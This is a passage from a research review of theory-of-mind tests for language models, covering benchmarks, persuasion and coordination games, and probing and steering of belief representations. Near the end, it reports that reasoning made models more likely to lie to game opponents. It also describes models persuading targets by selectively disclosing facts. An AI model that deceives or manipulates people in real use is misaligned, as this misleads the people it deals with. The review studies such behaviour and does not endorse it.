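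More reasoning seemed to lower scores. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the 15 answer options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% but lowered Qwen3-8B's score in direct mode from 55.7% to 51.0%.

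Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models given a list of places tended to search it for one they could justify instead of following the story to its end, and they use this shortcut to explain the options result. Their explanation for the effect of length is that a mathematician can check each step of a proof, whereas long reasoning about someone's mind may just add noise and overwrite a correct first impression.

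The second explanation doesn't fit their own results very well. Extra effort hurt performance on Hi-ToM, where the answers follow from fixed rules, much as in a logic puzzle. The effort setting made almost no difference on ToMBench, which has vaguer questions about motives and feelings.

### Answers that may have been cut off

A simpler explanation is that some models reached their output limit before answering. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. A token of English text is roughly four to five characters, so the limit is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster in that range. If the limit cut off R1's reasoning before it gave an answer, the question would have counted as wrong.

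Cut-off answers would explain several of the findings. Higher-order questions take longer to work through, so more answers would reach the limit. Making a model stop early and answer would raise its score, because even a hasty answer is sometimes right. Removing 15 options would shorten the reasoning and let more answers finish. The best thinking limit for Qwen3-32B on Hi-ToM was 2,000 tokens. If the general limit of 2,048 also applied to its ordinary run, both runs allowed almost the same amount of thinking, and the main difference was that one of them forced an answer.

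Relatively few cut-offs would be enough to produce the overall gap between the DeepSeek models. If R1 were as accurate as V3 whenever it finished, losing 21% of its answers would lower its accuracy from 69.4% to 54.9%. Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers were incomplete or which models had an adjustable limit, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The same is true for o3, since its hidden reasoning may not have counted towards the limit.

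Cut-offs can't be the full explanation. The researchers found real mistakes in the wrong answers they read, such as updating a character's belief after a move that happened when he had already left. Reasoning models also did slightly worse on ToMATO, where long wrong answers were less common. But other evidence gives little reason to think that extra reasoning is harmful in itself. Kim and colleagues reported that o1's all-questions score on FANToM rose from 28.3% at low effort to 37.9% at high effort. With Lei and colleagues' staged method, GPT-5.4 got every Hi-ToM question right at all three effort settings, and Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly as effort increased.

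The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues used stories that are a short paragraph long and easy to finish, and on these, thinking first let Claude catch mistakes it could already recognise. Hi-ToM's stories involve several people, many moves and a long list of options, and a model that keeps rechecking them may never reach an answer. Gong and colleagues write that most reasoning models have the ability but use a poor strategy, which is close to what de Haan and colleagues say about robustness.

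A comparison of Qwen3-32B's two modes supports the same conclusion. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, it answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only when reasoning and 39 only when answering directly. Much of this difference looks like unreliability on hard questions rather than the complementary strengths that Gong and colleagues infer. If success in one mode were unrelated to success in the other, chance would produce about 43 shared correct answers, not far below the actual 58. Small differences elsewhere in the study deserve similar caution, since DeepSeek-V3's ordinary Hi-ToM score is 69.4% in one comparison and 66.5% in another.

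### Which older failures are gone

In 2022, GPT-3 often gave an object's real location when asked where someone believed it was. The leading models no longer do this on simple stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% to the container where the character falsely believed the object was and 0% to the one that held it, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assigned only 12–35% to the correct answer.

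Reasoning models also mostly avoid the two failures that counted most heavily against davinci-003. On the new stories by de Haan and colleagues, every reasoning model passed the test with the phone call, and all but DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on the one with the friend's warning. The researchers do not report scores for the question about the man who moved the object himself.

GPT-5.4 answered 98.5% of BigToM's true-belief questions correctly. This doesn't prove that the newest models lack o1-preview's tendency to expect false beliefs, because o1-preview did almost as well on BigToM as a whole. Testing GPT-5.4 on the reworded ToMi stories would be more informative.

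In early 2026, models had still not solved the transfer stories with transparent containers and with "on", although people fail these too. Models also still made errors on conversations that someone joined late, and on long stories with nested beliefs when they had to organise the work themselves. None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so some of these failures may also have disappeared. Nearly all the scores come from questions about what somebody thinks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) found that, on false-belief tasks that required planning and action, GPT-5 did better than people and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse.

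## Whether models use the beliefs they can state

Someone who realises that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket can tell her that the marble has moved, take advantage of her mistake, or predict that she will walk to the basket. A test that only asks what Sally thinks doesn't show whether a model would do any of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between stating someone's belief and using it the "knowing-doing gap".

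### Two sentences and three questions

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured the gap with very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. The right answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

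The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the reader has to work out that Mary can't see inside the can. They cover ten everyday situations, including faults in second-hand goods and secrets on locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models they tested, where guessing would give 50%.

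| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

In the first column, a model that always answers "no" would score 100%, because the person is unaware in every story. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, may have got its 92% largely that way. The larger models also do well on tests where the right answer varies, so their scores on this question are easier to believe.

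Scores of 10% or 15% in the third column are far below chance, so the models consistently called the purchase unreasonable. They may have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, but a reader could also take "reasonable" to be about the outcome, and buying mouldy crisps is a bad one. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, which suggests that most people read this question as intended. GPT-5 still got more than a third of the answers wrong on the second question, which doesn't have this ambiguity.

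The researchers then tried to help three of the models. They put the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt as a reminder. Separately, they asked the model to think step by step.

| Model | Behaviour: no help | Reminder | Step by step | Judgement: no help | Reminder | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 62.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 25.8 | 35.2 |
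| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 |

The reminder contained only what the model had already inferred, yet it removed most of the errors about behaviour. So these models could usually infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know", but often didn't use what Mary knew unless the prompt mentioned it. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

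Step-by-step reasoning improved behaviour predictions less than the reminder did, because the model could reason at length about the wrong thing. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, reasoning that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, but it did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

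### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test whether a model can predict what others will do (literal theory of mind) but not whether it can adapt its own behaviour to them (functional theory of mind).

With people, they argue, a test of whether someone can predict what another person will do usually also tests whether they can act on that prediction. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket, a psychologist can reasonably expect the child to wait by the basket to surprise her. People use the same understanding to answer a question and to decide what to do. Language models don't do this reliably, so a correct prediction may have no effect on what the model does next.

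The researchers' simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that the model predicts, and functional theory of mind by the reward it loses:

lost reward = sum over all rounds of (reward for the best reply − reward the model earned).

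Against a partner who always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, a loss of 1 point a round compared with playing paper. The last column of the table shows what each player's loss would have been if it had made the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Lost reward per round | Lost reward if it had followed its predictions |
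|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but played about as badly as a random player. Mixtral also played well below the level its predictions allowed in two other repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game.

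The last row shows the opposite pattern. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, played slightly better than the learning program but predicted its partner's moves much less accurately. This supports the claim that a language model's skill at predicting moves can differ from its skill at choosing them. In rock, paper, scissors against a partner who reacted to its moves, the same model lost 0.91 points a round, compared with 0.22 for the learning program.

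These games are weaker evidence about theory of mind. Anyone who has seen a partner play rock fifty times can predict another rock without thinking about the partner's mind. The models could get high prediction scores just by continuing a record of the game, which is what they learn to do in training. Mixtral's "literal" ability was also fragile. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 60% when the researchers phrased the prediction as a question, and when it reasoned first, it did no better than guessing among three moves.

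Riemer and colleagues say they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, whether or not the player represents anyone's mental state. They also accept that prediction alone is enough for a system that advises people and leaves the decisions to them. Their results are a good reason to add tests of action, but the older tests are still useful.

### One model of the mind or several

Inconsistent answers also led Muchovej and colleagues to conclude that GPT-4o has no general theory of how mental states cause behaviour. They tested for three features such a theory should have: coherence, meaning it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstraction, meaning it works the same way in different settings; and consistency, meaning its predictions from mental states to actions match its inferences from actions to mental states.

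The test of the first feature describes a room with a closed box beside a character called Jason and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its answers best matched a set of rules that accounted for Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. Simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearby box, matched less well, even though the box is the right answer 85% of the time.

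The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination in the fruit task has a counterpart, with waiting in place of walking, so a model that applied the same principles to both should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs but 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

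However, the two tasks differ slightly. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that contains both fruits, but if he dislikes romance, he can't watch only the action in an action romance, so he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. The actual contents shouldn't affect his choice, which leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. The distant option is right in four of them in the fruit task, and it is defensible in another two in the festival task. Someone who followed the rules perfectly and chose to wait in those two cases would get a correlation of about 0.78 between the tasks, still well above GPT-4o's 0.48.

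The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain an action, then checked whether the explanation was consistent with the model's own predictions. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and the model infers that he thinks the box contains only the fruit he dislikes. If the model is told at the start that Jason believes this, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. The researchers also ran a stricter check, using Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states the model's action predictions implied. GPT-4o's predictions and inferences didn't fully agree on either check in either setting. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that they are "unrelated", which is a stronger claim. No people took the test, so nobody knows how closely an adult's predictions and inferences would agree.

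GPT-4o answered the fruit questions much as a person would, but its answers didn't carry over to the festival. This one case is enough to show that human-like answers on one task don't guarantee a general theory of mind, however well later models do. But it is weak evidence of how later models would do. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. They expect other models to fail too, because separate research suggests that language models struggle to recover causal structure from patterns in data, but they acknowledge that they tested only one.

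### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a player has to change the beliefs of another party, the target, to get them to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The target likes some of these effects, dislikes others, and doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals.

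The player wins by revealing the right two facts to the target, a program that always makes the best choice on the facts it has. The target believes what the player says and answers questions honestly, but never volunteers information. Suppose the player wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target, which favors safety and fast development, prefers C. The player can win it over to A by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the player reveals everything, the target will choose B, which fits its preferences even better.

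The player can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition. The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. The reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but its win rate in hidden games was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not reliably better than chance. It tended to disclose facts in its first message without asking what the target knew or wanted.

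*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with a newer model, o3. It also replaced the program with human targets, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values. The table shows how often the player won.

| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
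| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

The figures for human targets come from small groups, and the 94% is based on only 18 games. But o3 clearly did far better against people than against the program when the target's beliefs were hidden. In the role-playing games with hidden beliefs, it asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game on average. Human targets often volunteered information, and they may have given in when two proposals looked equally good to them. The researchers calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that the persuader has worked out what they believe.

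### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two copies of a model try to pick the same word without communicating. Players in such games look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. In this game, the best option depends on what the players know about each other.

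In one game, the first player is a tailor and the second a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both. If the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows the other's profession, the expected answer is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

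Fourteen models each played 90 games, covering ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three ways of wording the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in about 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. When neither player knew, most models failed almost every game unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even then they usually succeeded in only 10–30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly in this condition without that instruction.

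The last condition is the hardest to interpret. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches", which seems as sensible as "bicycle". No humans played the game, so there is no evidence that people would find the expected word more obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the professions and word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

In the second condition, the failures came mostly from the player who knew the partner's profession but didn't allow for the partner's ignorance. Rocca and colleagues often found mistakes in the models' written reasoning about what the other player knew, but in many games the model described both players' knowledge correctly and the pair still failed to coordinate. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified these errors, and the researchers had not yet formally checked its classifications against human ones.

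### Acting on what oneself and others know

The test in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closest to a false-belief story that the model has to act on. The model plays in a team of two against another team. It reads about people moving objects between containers and leaving or entering a room, and learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A right answer earns that player's team 1 point. The model can first ask or tell someone what is in a container, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

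If a teammate left before the object in the bag changed, the model should tell them. If the teammate already knows the right answer, the model should pass. If the model left the room while others stayed, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the object. When an opponent has to answer, the model can pass or lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, each in ten versions. Ten people recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment did well on every kind of scenario. Models older than GPT-5 mostly failed when they had to respond without writing out any reasoning. Under the same condition, the newest models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising gaps in its own knowledge. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect throughout. Reasoning also made them more likely to lie to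 opponents, although the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

Two further experiments help explain why models failed without reasoning. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed but kept the rules and costs. In the other, the models read the original stories and answered direct questions about what the players knew or believed. The table gives average scores for seven of the more capable models in the game and for six of those seven on the questions.

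| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (stating a false belief) |
| Whether the player who must answer is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% | not asked |

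The models in the third row could almost always say what a mistaken teammate believed, but when they had to act, they often paid to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed correctly. A habit of being helpful can't fully explain this, because the same models passed at the right times when they had the list.

The low scores on self-knowledge are at least partly due to models failing to recognise their own ignorance, since the same models also did badly when Ackerman simply asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container, with no penalty involved. The scoring may also have contributed. A model loses half a point for asking, so asking guarantees a net gain of only half a point if the teammate tells the truth. Passing is worth more on average if the chance that the object is still there is above 50%. A model that thinks nobody has touched the object would therefore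 be right to pass, though Ackerman counts this as an error.

### Planning, memory and skill at games

All four games require players to remember rules, compare rewards and sometimes plan several moves ahead, as well as understand other people. These auxiliary demands can greatly affect results. In MindGames, people won only 22% of the games in which they could see exactly what the target knew and wanted, yet nobody would conclude that they lack theory of mind. Moore and colleagues point out that players had to track up to 17 pieces of information, and suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions.

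A useful check is to give the model the relevant belief or prediction and see whether it then succeeds. In rock, paper, scissors, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play. It still lost 0.24 points a round, about three times as much as a learning program that had to discover the partner's habit for itself. The researchers attribute much of the problem to reasoning over a long record of past rounds. Poor game skill is a good explanation for this failure, since the model had already been told its partner's move.

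It only partly explains the MindGames results. o3 won most of the revealed games, so it could plan which facts to disclose. In the hidden games, the model also has to find out what the target thinks. In a small experiment (20 games per version), o1-preview's success rate rose from 20% to 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game. It reached 80% when the model had to choose explicitly between disclosing a fact and asking a question. So the model could use the target's answers once it asked for them. Moore and colleagues regard knowing to ask as an essential part of theory of mind, since it means recognising that the target may know and want different things. But a model could also fail to ask because it usually gives complete answers straight away. In the later study, they list planning, memory and a poor fit with an unforthcoming target among the other possible causes.

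Ackerman's controls are stronger. The more capable models did well in most situations once they had the list, so they understood the rules and could usually choose the right action. Models that answered at once became less accurate when the story included more changes in what the players knew, but adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect. Story length alone doesn't easily explain this difference. The objection does hold for the seven weakest models available, most of which did not benefit consistently from the list.

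Planning and memory can't explain much of the failure on SimpleToM, because the story is two sentences long and the model only has to choose between two actions. Reasoning has also helped less reliably on SimpleToM than on the other tests. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, correctly predicted what people like Mary would do only 64% of the time, while the best reasoning models were almost perfect at Ackerman's game. The instructions may account for some of the difference. The player in Ackerman's game reads in the rules that people outside the room don't know what happens inside it, whereas nothing in the story about the crisps draws attention to what Mary knows. The large effect of the reminder in SimpleToM fits this explanation, although the researchers didn't test the reminder on GPT-5.

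The gap may also be narrowing for tasks that explicitly require a model to work with beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, models had to give characters particular beliefs by sending them to different rooms to see what was there. The most recent models completed many of these tasks, but did worse when they had to create false beliefs, more beliefs or beliefs about beliefs. The researchers suggest that acting may no longer be reliably harder than answering questions for such models, though the tasks were simpler than most real situations.

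## What happens inside a model that passes

A correct answer, or even a sensible action, doesn't show how the model reached it. That matters to anyone who thinks a model has theory of mind only if its process resembles the human one. With an open model, researchers can record every number it computes and change any of them.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates them. Part of the update comes from attention heads, small components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. At the end of a question about Sally, for example, a head might bring forward the word "basket" from the start of the story. The model computes its answer from the numbers at the last token.

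### Reading a belief from the activations

In probing, a researcher records a model's activations as it processes many stories, then trains a simple classifier to predict something about each story from those activations. If the classifier works on new stories, the activations contain that information.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B, a small open model, by training classifiers on the activations of its attention heads. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The classifiers had to judge whether a statement following the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", was true and whether Noor believed it. For many heads, they could tell accurately whether the statement was true.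 For most heads, they did no better than guessing about Noor's belief, but for a group in the middle layers they were right more than 80% of the time.

So the model's activations contain information about Noor's belief, but the model may not use it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A classifier could tell perfectly from the activations at each colour word whether the colour was Anna's belief or the real one. But the part of those activations that controlled the answer carried only the colour. The models selected between Anna's belief and reality at the end of the question, so a researcher relying only on the classifier would have looked for that step in the wrong place.

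A failed probe proves little either, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by altering that information and checking whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of selected attention heads in the direction their classifiers associated with the character's false belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the shift.

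| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Both right for the same scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 → 66 | 95 → 85 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47 → 74 | 73 → 63 | 37 → 38 |

Pushing the models' activations in random directions had almost no effect. Pushing them in the direction that Zhu and colleagues found with belief questions improved Mistral overall, but DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, as we would expect if the push just made it name the outdated belief more often. The same direction also raised Mistral's score from 30% to 40% on predicting what a mistaken character would do. Later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations change with the wording of the prompt, although editing activations can correct them, according to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026).

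Causal mediation is a more exact version of the same idea. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer shifts. A large shift shows that the component matters for those prompts but not what it represents, since the copied output might contain the answer itself, the position of a word or something about a belief. Researchers need well-matched prompts to tell these possibilities apart. If the answer doesn't shift, another component may have compensated.

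*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used this method to trace how Llama-3-70B answers questions about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and stores the labels together. When asked about one character, it uses the labels to find the right drink. In one test, the right answer was coffee, the second drink in the story. The researchers copied in activations from another story, where the answer was tea, the first drink. The model then answered "beer", the first drink in its own story. The copied activations therefore held a pointer to a place in the text, not the word "tea". Copying activations in later layers did produce "tea".

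When the story stated that one character could see the other's actions, the model used a further step to bring in what the observed character had done. Prakash and colleagues ran these experiments on 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments explain its successes better than its failures.

### Why psychologists use photographs as a control

In the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990, a photograph that still shows the old scene replaces Sally's belief. The task doesn't require reasoning about a mind, so a child who passes it but fails the Sally-Anne test has a difficulty specific to beliefs.

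Brain researchers make the same comparison by scanning people as they read both kinds of story, then subtracting the activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs. As Sahin and colleagues recount, the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to the same content in photographs, maps or signs. The control isn't perfect, because an old photograph still records the past correctly, while Sally's belief about the present is wrong.

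### One signal for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues applied this control to attention heads, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads. They also added a Python task with no story.

| Task | The record keeps the old value | The record has the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves his taco truck | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move |
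| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

In Python, the first command makes a separate copy of a list, so changing one leaves the other as it was. The second only gives the same list another name, so a change shows up under both names.

The researchers built three kinds of matched pairs of prompts. In the first, the prompts differed in whether the record was out of date, but the researchers swapped the place names so that the right answer stayed the same. In the second, only the right answer differed. In the third, both differed. For each head, they copied its output at the last token from one prompt to the other. They then measured the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A change of 1 in this gap multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

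The heads that responded to an outdated record were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to a different answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. Their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the pattern for pairs in which both things changed. So the model seems to detect the mismatch first and then fetch the answer, largely with different heads. Gemma-2-27B-it, a model from another developer, had the same arrangement, with a correlation of 0.99 for the sum.

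The mismatch heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Their pattern of effects in belief stories had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for Python code. This suggests that the heads are not specialised for beliefs, since the belief stories did not stand apart from the other tasks and were closer to the code than the photographs were.

The same heads could still carry different signals in different tasks. To check, the researchers measured the average difference in the outputs of 22 mismatch heads between outdated and updated records in one task. They then added that difference to the same heads' outputs in another task. The table shows how far this moved the answer, as a percentage of the effect of the second task's own signal.

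| Prompts | Belief signal | Photograph signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph stories | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In belief stories, the signal from photographs shifted the gap by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from the stories' own signal. When the researchers shuffled the signals among the 22 heads, the effect nearly vanished. The weaker transfer in the other rows suggests that the tasks share a component but that photographs and code also involve something of their own.

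### What the shared signal represents

In these stories, the outdated answer is always the first place mentioned. An attention head that seems to detect outdated beliefs might therefore only be marking whichever place is mentioned first.

Sahin and colleagues examined this with representational similarity analysis. They calculated how much a head's output differed between every pair of prompts, then compared this grid of differences with the one expected if the output depended only on a particular feature, such as whether the record is outdated. A close match shows that the head's output varies with that feature, but not that the model uses it. Two features that always vary together also predict the same grid. In the stories, the predicted grids for "outdated" and "first place mentioned" had a correlation above 0.99, so the method could not separate the two features.

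The researchers therefore wrote 144 short programs in which position varied independently. The mismatch heads' grid had a correlation of 0.85 with the grid for copied and uncopied lists, but at most 0.21 with any grid based on position. In a second set of programs, which used several ways of writing the copy command, the correlation with copying fell to 0.29, below the 0.41 for the position of the item in question. The researchers then returned to causal mediation, keeping the answer in the same position in both prompts. The heads still affected the answer about as much as before, so their effect doesn't depend on a difference in position.

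In the second set, the heads' outputs also reflected whether the list was a copy, regardless of whether the item had changed. The outputs may therefore indicate that a record is separate from the original, rather than that it is wrong. Every copy in that set differed from the original somewhere, so a story in which Alice leaves and nobody moves anything would help distinguish the two. Her belief would be separate from the world but still true.

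### How far the signal controls the answer

In another experiment, Sahin and colleagues changed the model's activations just before the last layers and measured where 26 answer-fetching heads attended. Adding the false-belief signal to true-belief stories shifted their attention from the truck's new location towards the old one. The model then named the old location 31% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. A random change of the same size lowered accuracy to 86%.

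When the researchers removed the signal from false-belief stories, the heads shifted towards the new location, but the model still answered correctly 94% of the time, so the information must be able to reach the answer by other routes. Undoing the change in the 26 heads alone reversed 58% of the shift in answer scores on true-belief stories, but only 21% on false-belief stories.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested two models on only three story plots, each with one change and no beliefs about beliefs. They also don't rule out circuits specific to belief, or a very abstract template learned from many similar texts. Rote memory of Sally-Anne stories is a poor explanation, since it wouldn't make the same heads matter in Python.

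The case against a dedicated theory of mind is weaker, because the causal experiments changed activations only at the last token. By then the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move, the part of the task most concerned with minds. Questions about photographs don't require that inference, only tracking the order of events. Llama-3-70B processed statements about who could see whom well before the question, so experiments on the last token alone could miss a step specific to people.

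### Other signs of general machinery

Steele and colleagues found a similar overlap between beliefs and other contexts that differ from reality, such as paintings, hypotheticals and the past. For example, a flower might be red in reality, purple in a painting and white in Alice's opinion. They found a small set of directions in a model's activations that switched its answer from the real colour to the colour in one context, then tested those directions in the other contexts. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, this transfer scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Transfer between belief and the other contexts was no weaker than transfer among the others.

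But those texts stated each belief outright, so this result is about how a model looks up a belief, not how it infers one from what someone saw. In the companion paper, Qwen2.5-3B couldn't reliably make that inference, but the 7-billion-parameter version could. When two people painted a cup different colours and Steele and colleagues changed which of them the observer had seen, the larger model's answer about the observer's belief changed 99% of the time.

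One experiment may help explain why models can state a belief without acting on it. Models read an object's colour and a rule for sorting objects by colour, and the researchers then edited the models' activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit always changed the colour the model reported but never changed how it sorted the object. In another model, it changed the sorting about half the time. The models seem to store a fact partly separately for reporting and for reasoning, although nobody has repeated the experiment with a character's belief.

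*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined parameters instead of activations. The researchers estimated which parameters mattered most for stories like Kosinski's, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and overwrote the remaining ones with an average value. In Llama 3 8B, overwriting at most 0.003% of the parameters lowered the average score on Kosinski's tasks from 62% to 49%. Random changes had no such effect.

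Most of the models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a general knowledge test, so the damage wasn't specific to theory of mind. The parameters affect how a model encodes the positions of words, and Jamba, a model without that encoding method, scored slightly higher after the change. The researchers also tried 25 sizes of change for each model and reported the most harmful, which exaggerates the effect.

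Some scores even rose. The chat version of Llama 3 8B improved from 87.5% to 96% on stories with a misleading label, but fell from 41% to 17% when the character had opened the container. It seems to have become more likely to repeat the label. In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, one of the researchers says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The results support the more modest claim that a model that loses track of word positions also does badly on belief stories.

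### Does the mechanism predict which altered stories fail?

A signal that marks a character's record as outdated can give the right answer only if the model has detected whether that record was updated. This suggests that models should do well when a story states how the character learned the truth and badly when the model has to infer it. Newer models fit this pattern, since they usually pass the phone-call story and fail the one about the cat in the transparent box.

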